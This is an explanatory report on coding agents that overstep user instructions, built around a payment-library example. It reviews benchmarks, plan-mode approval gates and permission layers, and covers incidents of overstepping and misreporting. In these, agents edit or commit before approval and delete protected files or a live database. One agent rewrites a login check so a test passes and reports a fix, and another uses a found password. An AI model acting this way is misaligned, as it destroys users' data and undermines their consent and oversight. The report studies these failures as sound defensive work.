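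An experiment could separate the three. Researchers would train four copies of one model on the same coding jobs, each with a list of agreed items and a simulated user who approves the plan only after some discussion. Two of the copies would lose points for changes made before approval. One copy from each pair would also have a grader that checked every agreed item, while the other's grader ran only a few tests. All four would then do new jobs in which every item was possible. The possibilities predict different results:

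| Possible cause | Effect of penalising early changes | Effect of checking every item |
|---|---|---|
| One tendency to press on | Fewer early starts, more deferral | Less deferral, more early starts |
| Separate gaps in grading | Fewer early starts, deferral unchanged | Less deferral, early starts unchanged |
| Disregard for what was agreed | Less of both | Less of both |

The experiment would need about 350 test jobs for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in early starts from 6% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two models trained with identical rewards can still turn out differently.

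## Writing the assignment: what may start, what must wait, when to ask

The developer can't change how a company trained the model, but she can choose how to word the assignment. A good assignment states the results she wants, what the agent may do now, what must wait for a named signal, when the agent should ask, and when it may leave something for later. Her message to the shop's agent left out most of this. She asked for a plan and said to change nothing until she approved it, but she didn't say which words would count as approval or what the agent should do about an item it couldn't finish.

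### An assignment for the payment library

She could have written this instead:

> Replace our old payment library with the new one. The job is done when customers can pay and get refunds, the shop retries charges that fail for a temporary reason, the payment company's messages update orders, our stored records are in the new format, tests cover all of this, and the old library is gone. For now, read the code, run the existing tests and send me a plan. Use only the key for the test account. Change no files and install nothing until I write "start the replacement". My questions and comments don't count as approval. Once I write that phrase, you may edit the project and install the new library, but get a separate yes from me just before you convert live records, remove the old library, or charge or refund a real customer. Keep the old library until everything else works, because the shop needs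 it to pay refunds. If you are missing a fact, look for it in the project first. Ask me when a wrong guess would be slow to undo, and while you wait, do the work that doesn't depend on my answer. Decide small things yourself and list them in your report. Leave nothing for later unless I agree. If something blocks you, tell me what you tried and what you need, then carry on with the rest.

Each part guards against something that went wrong in the shop or easily could have:

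| Part of the assignment | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The list of results | A "complete" replacement with no refunds |
| Reading, testing and planning now | An agent that asks whether it may look at the code |
| One named key | A test charge on a real customer's card |
| The exact signal | Three files edited while she was still asking questions |
| A separate yes for live records, removal and real money | One approval that seems to cover every later step |
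| The rule for asking | The agent deciding alone whether customers re-enter their cards |
| No delay without agreement | "Phase 2" |
| The old library goes last | A shop that can't pay refunds at all |

The list of results describes what the shop should be able to do, because an agent can meet a narrower target in the wrong way. In one run by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code was asked to make a failing test pass. The test failed because a login check blocked it, so Claude Code rewrote the check to let everyone through and reported that it had fixed the fault.

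Naming the key matters for a similar reason. In another run, the user asked the agent to put a program on a test server. The agent searched the command history for a database password, found one and used it. The program went up, but nobody had offered the agent that password.

The signal should be a phrase the developer would never write by accident, which rules out "OK" and "sounds good".

She could add the five reasons for delay that Feld accepts, but here she would rather hear about each obstacle and decide for herself. Most jobs need far fewer than seven points. "Fix the typo in the footer and change nothing else" is a good assignment. The payment library job needs more because the work takes hours and involves customers' money.

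### How much a written limit helps

Qu and colleagues tested what happens when the limits are missing. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, with the same task, files and scoring rules. The versions differed only in a block of text headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the user permitted, so any consistent difference in results should come from that block.

Claude Code was running Z.ai's GLM-4.6 when its rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of the 76 scenarios) without the block. If the block made no difference, each of those 13 scenarios would have been equally likely to go the other way, and the chance of all 13 going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, about 1 in 4,100.

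Removing the block also raised the rate for two other models in Claude Code, from 3.9% to 15.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

The paper treats this result as a warning to anyone who designs such tests. An agent given a list of permitted actions may just compare its next step with the list, so a good score doesn't show that it can work out the limits for itself.

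This is less of a worry for the shop's developer, who wants the files left alone and needn't care whether the agent used judgment or matched the words in her instructions. But those instructions cover only what she mentions. If she lists live records and real cards but forgets the customer mailing list, she is relying on the agent's judgment to protect it.

The effect was also much smaller in the main test, OverEager-Bench, which has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. This test varied five features at once, including the style of the request, the number of distracting files and how clearly the user had stated the limits.

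| How the scenario stated the limits | GLM-4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| A hint in a project file | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Explicitly | 11.8% | 10.1% |

These out-of-scope rates in Claude Code are in the expected order, but the drops of 2.6 and 3.1 points are not statistically significant. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 paired scenarios by hand and consider the larger effect there an upper bound. The paired result was also less stable. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the block was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

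A written limit probably helps, but the developer shouldn't expect it to eliminate overreach. In one OverEager-Bench run, the limits were explicit and a file in an old folder was marked "do not delete". The agent deleted that file anyway, along with a database script the company had to keep for legal reasons. In Lim and Neo's test, one model broke a written rule in 13 of 100 runs. The harness should also enforce the limit for anything she can't risk losing.

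### Products that stop to ask

The largest differences in OverEager-Bench were between products. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in all four:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

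The researchers describe OpenHands as asking before it continues and the other three products as more permissive. Across the models tested, OpenHands went out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs and the others in 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so its lower rate didn't come from doing less.

The researchers had switched off confirmation steps, which block an action until someone approves it, in every product so that the runs could proceed without a person. Those steps therefore can't explain why OpenHands held back, and the result isn't evidence for using them. The cause could be OpenHands' built-in instructions, its tools, or a tendency to stop and talk to the user, and the test can't separate these.

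The rates are probably somewhat too high. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the automatic rules had flagged. Most of the disagreements involved one type of scenario.

### Wording that tempts an agent to overstep

AuthorizationBench, the test by Zhang and colleagues, covers more than coding. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks, 32 of which involve software development. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

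Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the runs. The best combination of model, effort and harness did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. Every task contained some pressure to overstep, so a developer shouldn't expect agents to overstep in one in five ordinary jobs.

The overall rate of overstepping was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%), but the effect differed by model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort than at low effort (13.9% against 17.0%), while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6% against 16.2%). Clear limits are therefore still needed at a higher reasoning setting.

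Five of the fourteen pressures in the test come from the user's own instructions or settings, so a developer can do something about them. The shop examples here are invented:

| Pressure | How it might look in the shop | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | "Sort out payments" | The list of results in the assignment |
| Two possible readings | "Drop the old customer table" | "Stop using the old customer table, but don't delete it" |
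| An expired instruction | Last month's "skip the tests for now", still in the agent's memory | "Tests are part of this job" |
| Goals with no ranking | "Finish today" and "test everything" | "Testing matters more than finishing today" |
| Conflicting permissions | A standing file says "commit freely", but her message says to change nothing | "This message overrides the standing file" |

One successful trial doesn't prove that the wording works. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three, and it finished the task within its authorisation all three times in only 63.6%. A developer who wants to reuse an assignment should try it several times on a copy of the project.

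### Whether asking makes agents more careful

Agents in AuthorizationBench could message the user at any time, and they did so before finishing the task in 2,182 runs, about a third of the total. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in runs where the agent messaged the user before finishing.

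The comparison can't show that asking questions reduces unauthorised actions, because nobody randomly assigned which runs would include questions. An agent may be more cautious in some runs than in others, and a cautious run would contain both more questions and fewer unauthorised actions. Tasks of the same type also differ. Some may prompt an obvious question and give the agent little reason to act without authorisation, and the adjustment wouldn't correct for that.

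The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It had a list of forbidden actions and instructions to refuse any of them, however the agent justified the request. A tired developer might read half the message and approve it. If asking did reduce overreach in the test, part of the benefit came from refusals that real people won't always give.

In 313 runs the agent both asked the user something and overstepped. In 214 of those, it asked only after it had first overstepped, so the question couldn't have prevented that first overstep. Excluding these 214 runs would make asking look even better, but it would be unfair because it would remove only failures from the group that asked.

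Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the link as causal. One such study could give agents in a random half of the runs an instruction to ask before any step outside the request, and have people answer their questions without seeing a list of forbidden actions. Until then, the better argument for including a rule about questions is that they can save time.

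### When a question is worth the interruption

A question costs the developer some attention, and a wrong guess costs her the time to find and undo it. The agent should ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of undoing it > cost of the interruption.

The idea that software should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks before it acts or asks the user is older than coding agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, trace it to Horvitz, who argued for it in 1999.

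Suppose an interruption takes five minutes of the shop developer's time. The agent thinks customers can keep their saved cards, but there is a 10% chance that this is wrong, and changing the checkout afterwards would take 180 minutes. Guessing would lead to an average of 0.10 × 180 = 18 minutes of rework, which is more than five, so the agent should ask. By the same calculation, it should ask about anything that takes three hours to undo if the chance of being wrong is above 5/180, or roughly 3%.

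Now suppose the agent is choosing a name for a new file. There is a 2% chance that the developer would want another name, and renaming the file takes two minutes. The expected loss is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 minutes, less than three seconds, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Even if its guess were certain to be wrong, renaming the file would take less time than asking.

A wrong guess takes longer to undo as other work comes to depend on it. A wrong guess about saved cards might take ten minutes to reverse before the agent has written any code, and an afternoon once the data migration has run. So a question that the agent can skip in the first hour of one job may be essential in the third hour of another.

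An agent shouldn't use the expected-loss formula to decide whether to ask before an irreversible action, because nobody can honestly put a number on the loss. Suppose the agent wants to delete the old payment records, puts the chance of a mistake at 1 in 1,000 and values the loss at 40 hours. The expected loss is 2.4 minutes, so under the rule it needn't ask. But the 1 in 1,000 is the agent's own estimate, the 40 hours assumes that someone could rebuild the records, and some of the loss would fall on customers.

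The rule also does not override an approval gate, because it applies only to missing information, and the gate reserves a decision for the developer. An agent that is 99% sure she will approve the plan still has to wait until she does.

### Searching first, and working while waiting

Sometimes the answer is already in the project. Wang and colleagues include this in a mathematical model of agents that can search, ask or carry on with other work. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

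*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ).

Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't there at all. Suppose the agent needs to know how many times the shop should retry a charge. There is a 60% chance that the answer is there (*p* = 0.6), and a 50% chance that a search finds it if it is (α = 0.5). The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. If a search takes the equivalent of one minute and a question takes five, another search is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 20%. The agent should therefore ask if the first two searches fail.

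In the model, an agent with other work to do may also be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it continues. The last sentence of the assignment's rule on questions is there because the agent can build the webhooks while the developer thinks about retries.

When one person supervises several agents, each question takes up that person's time and can also delay answers to other agents. Wang and colleagues give the example of two agents waiting for the same developer. One needs to know which time zone a daily sales report should use, and the other whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In simulations, a method that took such delays into account cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

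The model assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and that every answer is right. Real agents have to estimate how likely they are to be wrong, and the evidence suggests they don't do this well.

### How well agents choose their questions

*Ambig-SWE*, a 2025 study, removed details from coding tasks and let agents ask for them. It reports results up to 74% better than in runs where the agents couldn't ask. But the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they were unreliable at judging when to ask.

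*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers count both missed and needless questions. Each of its 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, has three to five deliberately planted gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory requirements. The agent can ask a simulated person, who gives useful answers only to questions about those gaps.

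These are the results for software engineering:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

"Solved" means solved at least once in three attempts. Every model missed most of the gaps, and between 44% and 74% of the questions were off target. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the gaps, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were off target.

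The drop in solved tasks is steep partly because Trinh and colleagues built the tasks so that an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The simulated person also dismissed questions about anything other than those gaps as irrelevant, even ones a real colleague might have found sensible. All four models now have successors, so the percentages may be out of date.

The researchers combine the last two columns into one score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so that an agent can't score well by asking about everything. *P* is the share of questions that address a gap, and *R* is the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has *R* = 80% but *P* = 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. When the researchers trained a smaller model with a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, so companies could train this skill directly.

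Needless questions can harm the work as well as annoy the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested agents that asked a simulated user questions before starting. Results often levelled off or got worse as the agents asked more questions, because the extra answers added irrelevant or unusable information. An agent can also hand a problem back too soon, as a few did in *Knowing When to Stop*.

Many gaps in an assignment appear only once the work is under way, so the assignment should allow questions during the job as well as at the start. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The shop's agent might not discover that some customers have two saved cards until it reads the stored records.

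Filtering the questions is more promising. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that collects possible questions, checks which ones bear on how the program should behave, and then asks a limited number or stops. It also drops questions that the request or an earlier reply has already answered. A developer can write the relevance check as a one-line instruction: "Before you ask, check that a different answer would change what you build."

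### What the model makers expect

The companies' published rules leave much of this to the model's judgment. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to the rule for asking, but it gives no numbers. An agent could still name a file without asking under the Spec, since OpenAI expects agents to fill in such details.

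Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and decision procedures, and it tries to explain the rules it does want Claude to follow. It wrote the document for its mainline models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

A developer who wants a firm limit therefore has to set it herself, and it makes sense to explain it too. In the last point of the assignment, the developer explains that the shop needs the old library to pay refunds. That reason gives an agent grounds to leave the library's settings and its account with the payment company alone, even though the developer mentions neither there.

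How often the agent should check in depends partly on the developer. *Hedwig* (2026) includes a small survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The assignment suits the larger group fairly well, because it has the agent stop for the plan, the live records and the removal of the old library. If the agent still interrupts her about trivial choices, she can add a line such as "you choose file names, log messages and the layout of the tests".

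## Approving a plan before work starts

The assignment tells the agent to wait for the phrase "start the replacement", but the agent waits only if the model follows that instruction. Most coding agents now have a plan mode meant to hold off work until the developer approves the plan. In some products, the harness refuses edits while the mode is on, which makes it a hard gate. In others, the mode mainly adds instructions to the model's context, so it is a soft gate that is easy to turn on and off.

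### From the request to the approval

In Claude Code, planning the payment library would go like this:

1. The developer presses Shift+Tab or starts her message with `/plan`.
2. The agent reads the project, runs commands to explore it, and asks her about anything it can't settle alone, such as whether customers will have to enter their cards again.
3. The agent writes the plan to a file.
4. The agent calls a tool that marks the plan as finished, and the harness shows her the plan.
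5. She approves it, or chooses to keep planning and types what should change.
6. If she approves, the harness changes the session's permissions and the agent starts editing.

Her question about why webhooks come before refunds belongs between steps 4 and 6. She can ask it and three more without leaving plan mode.

According to *Plan Mode*, an unofficial analysis of source code recovered from Claude Code 2.1.88, the plan goes into a file so that the user can edit it in an ordinary text editor and so that it survives when the harness summarises a long conversation. The harness also keeps reminding the model that it is still planning. The first, sixth and eleventh reminders contain the full instructions, and the ones in between are one line each.

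When a developer approves the plan in step 6, she also decides how closely to supervise several hours of work, even if she thinks she is only judging the plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, one menu option approves the plan and turns on auto mode, while another approves it but has her review each edit. If she started the session with bypass permissions, a setting that skips almost all checks, the first option switches to that instead of auto mode.

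*Plan work with agents in VS Code*, Microsoft's guide to GitHub Copilot in its code editor, treats approving a plan and approving tool actions as separate decisions. Some sessions in the editor have a button that approves the plan without starting work on it.

### Which gates are hard

Nearly all of the products use Shift+Tab or `/plan` and end with a request for approval, but they differ in what happens if the model tries to edit a file before approval.

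| Product | How the user approves | What stops an early edit | Type of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A menu choice | The harness, unless bypass permissions are available | Hard, with an exception |
| Cursor | A button that starts the build | The harness, according to Cursor's staff | Hard by the company's account |
| Codex | A prompt to implement the plan | Instructions, unless the user also selects read-only access | Apparently soft |
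| Copilot CLI | An approval prompt | Instructions, judging by reports from early 2026 | Apparently soft |
| Copilot in VS Code | A button on the plan card | Microsoft's guide doesn't say | Unclear |
| Antigravity | A review step or a chat message | Instructions, judging by users' reports | Apparently soft |

Claude Code's approval gate may have changed within a year. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2025) describes what he found when he read the implementation of plan mode in December 2025. The editing tools were still available, though he had expected them to become read-only, and the only enforcement he saw was a short prompt forbidding edits. The main thing users couldn't reproduce with their own prompt was the confirmation screen at the end.

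Anthropic now states that edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where bypass permissions are available. Anthropic may have tightened this restriction since Ronacher looked, or he may have seen what is now the exception, since he normally ran Claude Code with every permission granted. Claude Code needs the editing tool during planning because the agent uses it to write the plan, but a harness can offer a tool and still block particular calls to it.

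The unofficial *Plan Mode* analysis claims that the permission system intercepts writes. But the code it quotes for the main agent shows how the harness saves and restores permission settings, not how it refuses an edit. Anthropic's own description is therefore better evidence that plan mode actually blocks edits.

Plan mode has two weak points besides the exception. First, shell commands can also change files, and when auto mode is available, a second model decides which commands may run during planning. That model missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test, so it is a weaker safeguard than blocking the commands outright. Second, pressing Shift+Tab exits plan mode without approving anything. If auto mode is available and bypass permissions are not, Claude Code then switches to auto mode without asking for confirmation.

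Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes the steps and the final click to build but doesn't explain what stops the agent from editing files before then. The clearest explanation is a support reply in *Cursor ignores rules and policies*, a thread on the company's forum. A user had complained that the agent kept starting before he had approved his tickets, despite a written rule and a required approval date. Cursor's staff replied that such a rule is "a soft constraint", whereas Plan Mode blocks file changes "at the harness level" until the user clicks Build.

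Another reply doesn't fit that account. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a thread about the older Composer 1.5 model, Cursor's staff wrote that planning mode "sometimes ignores its limits" with various models. They recommended starting a fresh chat because the model is more likely to lose the constraint in a long one. If the harness does the blocking, the length of the chat shouldn't matter. Cursor may have strengthened the block between the two replies, but the later one links to a thread titled "Composer 2 making changes in Plan mode".

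OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends plan mode for complex or ambiguous tasks, so that the agent can gather context and ask questions first. In *Plan Mode Mechanics*, Vaughan (2026) writes that plan mode relies on a prompt telling the model not to edit and does not block edits itself. He suggests working on a separate branch when the task is risky. His source is a blog, not OpenAI, but his account is consistent with OpenAI's advice that users who want to plan without changes switch to read-only access with the `/permissions` command. The operating system helps enforce that limit, so a Codex user who wants a hard gate should use both plan mode and read-only access.

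GitHub (2026) added plan mode to Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, in January 2026. GitHub says the agent saves its plan and waits for approval before implementing it. Several users reported that the agent made edits, and even a commit, in plan mode, so early versions seem to have relied on the model to wait.

Copilot's plan card in VS Code has better controls. Users can comment on individual lines and send the comments without approving the plan, and the approval button is disabled while any feedback is pending. Microsoft warns that asking an agent to plan and wait "does not change the session's permissions", but doesn't say whether selecting Plan mode blocks edits. An older planning agent in the same editor has read-only access to the project by default, but in February 2027 Microsoft will remove the system that agent runs on.

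Google's Antigravity, a development environment built around agents, appears to offer the least protection of the six. Google says the agent takes in a user's comments on a plan "without stopping its execution flow". That suits someone steering work already in progress, but not someone who hasn't agreed to the work. By June 2026, users in *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?* could no longer find the button for planning. They advised each other to ask for a plan in the prompt, but one said this didn't always work.

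xAI and Google have stricter designs. The harness for xAI's coding agent rejects edits to anything except the plan file until the user approves the plan, and this review still happens when the user turns on the setting that approves everything else. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes Google's mode, which limits the agent to a subset of its tools so that it can read the project but not modify it.

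### How plan gates have failed

Users' bug reports show several ways an agent can get past the plan approval step. Each report covers a single case, often with an incomplete record of what happened, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often any product fails.

In the "let's use it" case from *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, Cursor's staff first asked about a setting that lets the agent move from planning to building without confirmation. The user confirmed that the switch had been automatic. At first the staff couldn't reproduce the problem. The design fault was that an ordinary remark could count as approval to start building. A better model would misread fewer remarks, but if the user had to press a button to approve the plan, a misread remark couldn't start the work.

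When a question in Cursor's Plan Mode times out, the agent keeps working instead of waiting for an answer, which Cursor's staff called a known issue. They suggested adding a written rule that tells the agent never to edit in plan mode, but admitted this wasn't perfect. Such a rule relies on the agent to follow it, while the failed wait was meant to be enforced by the software.

Sometimes the mode appears to change by itself. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user returned to his desk to find that Cursor had left plan mode and created almost 50 files from an unfinished plan. He also reported deleted files and lost data. Cursor's staff replied that they already knew the agent could execute without confirmation and were working on the problem.

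He had the agent analyse the failure, and it concluded that the tool that creates plans was marking them as approved. Cursor's staff found this helpful, but the agent couldn't see the product's internal state, so its diagnosis is a guess. More usefully, the agent found in its record of the conversation an instruction to implement the plan, formatted as a message from the user, which he said he had never sent.

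Another Cursor user described the same thing in *AI implementing plans without acceptance*. He had asked for the plan as a file, but the agent switched modes and began to code. When he challenged it, it claimed he had written "Implement the plan as specified, it is attached for your reference." Cursor's staff called the behaviour "a confirmed bug" and said the agent had hallucinated the user's message.

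The two models are unlikely to have invented the message independently, because its wording is almost the same in both users' reports, down to the instructions about the to-do list. It is more likely that the product inserts this text when someone clicks Build, and that something triggered it without a click. If so, the model did follow an instruction, and the fault was in the harness, which presented its own text as the user's words.

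An agent can also treat feedback on a plan as permission to start. In *Planning-Mode outbreak*, an Antigravity user was still refining a plan when, for the second time, the agent started to carry it out. Another user replied that "Planning" was a misnomer, because the setting only made the agent think harder about its answers.

A report about Copilot CLI version 0.0.416 describes a less clear case. When the agent presented its plan, the user told it in the feedback box to implement the feature, and it did. The user argued that it should have asked him to leave plan mode first. But most people would read his words as approval, so the main fault was that the same box could be used both to criticise a plan and to start it.

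Plans left over from earlier tasks are another risk. In *Agent Ignored PLAN Mode and Implemented Without User Approval* (issue 1176 for Copilot CLI), the GitHub user armaansood described an agent that edited three files, then committed and pushed the changes without approval. The agent had found an old plan file when it tried to create a new one, and armaansood suspected that it mistook the new request for a continuation of the old work. Another Copilot CLI user complained that the tool loaded plans from previous sessions and treated text written by an agent as the user's instructions.

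In another Copilot CLI report, about version 0.0.411, the user asked the agent to check whether a program's logs were reaching the system that stores them and to say what needed doing. The agent found a real bug, left plan mode without telling him and fixed it. The fix was correct, but it had reached the project's main branch before he noticed. Unlike the Cursor faults, the Copilot faults are known only from users' accounts, which the company has not confirmed.

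### The Replit code freeze

The best-known case of an agent ignoring a soft gate involved Replit's agent, which builds and hosts apps. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing it on an app with a live database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the database's records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was working on a planning and chat mode and would separate test databases from live ones.

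Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* now describes a Plan setting in which users can discuss the work with the agent "without modifying any code". That would have given Lemkin a clearer way to call a freeze. But he lost data, not code, so the separate databases probably offer more protection against a repeat.

### What a sound gate needs

The harness has to block changes until the user approves the plan. The block should cover every way of making a change, including shell commands, database access and helper agents that the main agent starts. If it covers the file editor but lets a shell command overwrite the same file, it will stop most accidental changes but not an agent that deliberately works around it.

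The user also needs a separate control for approval, such as a button, that the agent can't press and an ordinary chat message can't trigger. The harness can then record who pressed it and when. This control would have prevented the "let's use it" case, and it would make it easy to detect an approval message with no matching click. It would also be better than the phrase "start the replacement" in the developer's assignment, because the model would not have to interpret the user's words to recognise approval.

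If she doesn't answer, the agent should keep waiting for her approval. This may delay a job left overnight until morning, but the agent can use some of that time to read more code and improve the plan. If she would rather let it proceed without her, she can approve part of the work in advance, such as the new library and the charges.

Finally, an approval should apply to one version of the plan. Suppose the developer approves eight items, and an hour later the agent rewrites the plan file to put refunds in "Phase 2". If the approval covers whatever the file contains, the agent has changed the agreement on its own. The harness could prevent this by storing a copy of the approved text and, if the items change, blocking work until she approves them again. It needn't do this for small corrections, such as a change to a test file's name.

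Current products partly support plan approval. According to the unofficial *Plan Mode* analysis, Claude Code sends the approved text back to the model and can label it as edited by the user. In VS Code, Copilot saves the user's edits to the plan before submitting her approval, so she doesn't approve an outdated copy.

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a training lesson, recommends saving the approved plan in the project's history and checking the finished changes against it. If the work departs from the plan, the plan should be updated in the same commit. Updating the plan keeps the record accurate but doesn't mean anyone agreed to the change. For the shop, a reviewer should compare the finished work with the version of the plan the developer approved as well as the latest one.

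### When planning is worth the time

For small jobs, producing and reading a plan may take longer than the work itself. Cursor suggests skipping the plan for quick changes and for tasks the user has done many times. Microsoft gives similar advice for small, well-defined edits.

The gate saves time on average when

chance of a wrong approach × share of wrong approaches the user spots in the plan × time to undo one > time spent on the plan.

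Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan takes 15 minutes of the developer's time and that she spots half of the wrong approaches by reading it. If a wrong approach to the payment library would take four hours to undo, planning saves time on average when the chance of a wrong approach is above 15 / (0.5 × 240), or 12.5%. If a wrong approach to a new button would take 20 minutes to undo, planning loses time on average even when the agent is certain to get it wrong. Like the rule for asking questions, this calculation doesn't apply to harm she can't undo.

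Anthropic seems to have different rules for its own staff about when an agent should plan. The source code examined in *Plan Mode* has two versions of these instructions. The public version counts adding a delete button as a task that needs a plan, while the employee version treats the path as clear enough to start. *Plan Mode* suggests that outside users need more protection from rework. Employees may also be better at spotting and correcting an agent's mistakes.

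A comment in the same source code gives rare figures on how often users reject plans. It covers two weeks of use ending on 2 March 2026, with a sample size of 26.3 million. Users rejected about 20% of plans shorter than 2,000 characters and 50% of those longer than 20,000. The average plan was 6,207 characters long.

A user who wants only one more test also has to send the plan back, so a rejection doesn't always mean the approach was wrong. Still, if a fifth of even the short plans needed changes, the review was more than a formality. Length may not cause the rejections, since harder tasks need longer plans and also give the agent more to get wrong. Anthropic was testing shorter plans, including a limit of 40 lines, which could show whether length or difficulty is responsible, but the comment includes only the figures from before the change.

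### What studies of joint planning have found

GitHub tells Copilot users that models succeed more often when they have a concrete plan, but gives no figures. Research on people and agents planning together is still limited, and the two most relevant studies didn't involve coding.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which a researcher and an agent edit a shared plan and divide its steps between them. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, the agent was easier to steer with this tool than with a chat interface, and the tool was no harder to use. This supports letting developers edit the plan directly, as Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot do, instead of making them describe each change in a message.

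*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and varied how much they took part in planning and execution. The agents could work well when the plan was good and the user was involved as needed during execution. But people also put too much trust in plans that merely looked plausible.

Any approval gate has this problem, however firmly the harness enforces it, because a user who approves a bad plan has authorised the mistake. The shop's plan looked sensible, with eight items in a reasonable order, but it left out that removing the old library depended on working refunds. Anthropic's lesson suggests asking the agent what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives it rejected. If the developer had asked what item 8 could break, she would probably have heard about the refund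 code before she approved the removal.

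## Limiting what the agent may do without asking

Approving the payment plan lets the agent start on the eight items, but it doesn't settle which commands the agent may run, which accounts it can reach, or whether anyone can undo a mistake. Those limits are part of the permission scope. Writing them into the assignment works only if the model interprets them as the user does. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models that had only a prompt to control what they allowed. One accepted "please execute this" as enough authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation. The other two demanded confirmation even for some legitimate operations.

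The harness, the operating system and the services the agent uses can enforce limits however the model reads its instructions.

### The layers of a permission scope

The outermost limit on an agent is the set of tools its harness provides. An agent without a deployment tool can't call one, even if it wrongly concludes that the plan includes deployment. But a shell, which runs typed commands, can replace most missing tools, so removing the deployment tool achieves little if the agent can run the deployment command in a shell.

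For the remaining tools, the harness can apply rules that allow particular calls, refuse them or require the user's approval for them. A refusal still holds after a summary has dropped the user's instructions from the model's context. But rules usually match the text of a command, and a short command can start a long program. For example, a rule that allows `npm test` also lets the agent run any code it has just put in the tests.

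By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of those rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, so in practice it can do almost anything.

Under narrower rules, the agent still has to ask the user for approval often. *Aegis OS* (2026) replayed 52 real coding sessions against a typical list of rules, which allowed edits inside the project and common commands but required approval for actions such as deletions and chained commands. The agent would have interrupted the user on 28.54% of the 28,087 tool calls, or about 154 times per session.

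A sandbox limits what a program can reach while it runs, whatever the command looks like. Claude Code's sandbox isolates files and the network, and the agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). This can stop damage that neither the user nor the model predicted, such as a setup script that deletes files elsewhere on the computer. The sandbox also cuts permission prompts by 84%, according to a figure from Anthropic cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). But Anthropic admits that someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

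A sandbox also doesn't check whether the work inside it is what the user asked for. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than expected within their permitted workspace. The shop's three early edits would also have been inside the sandbox.

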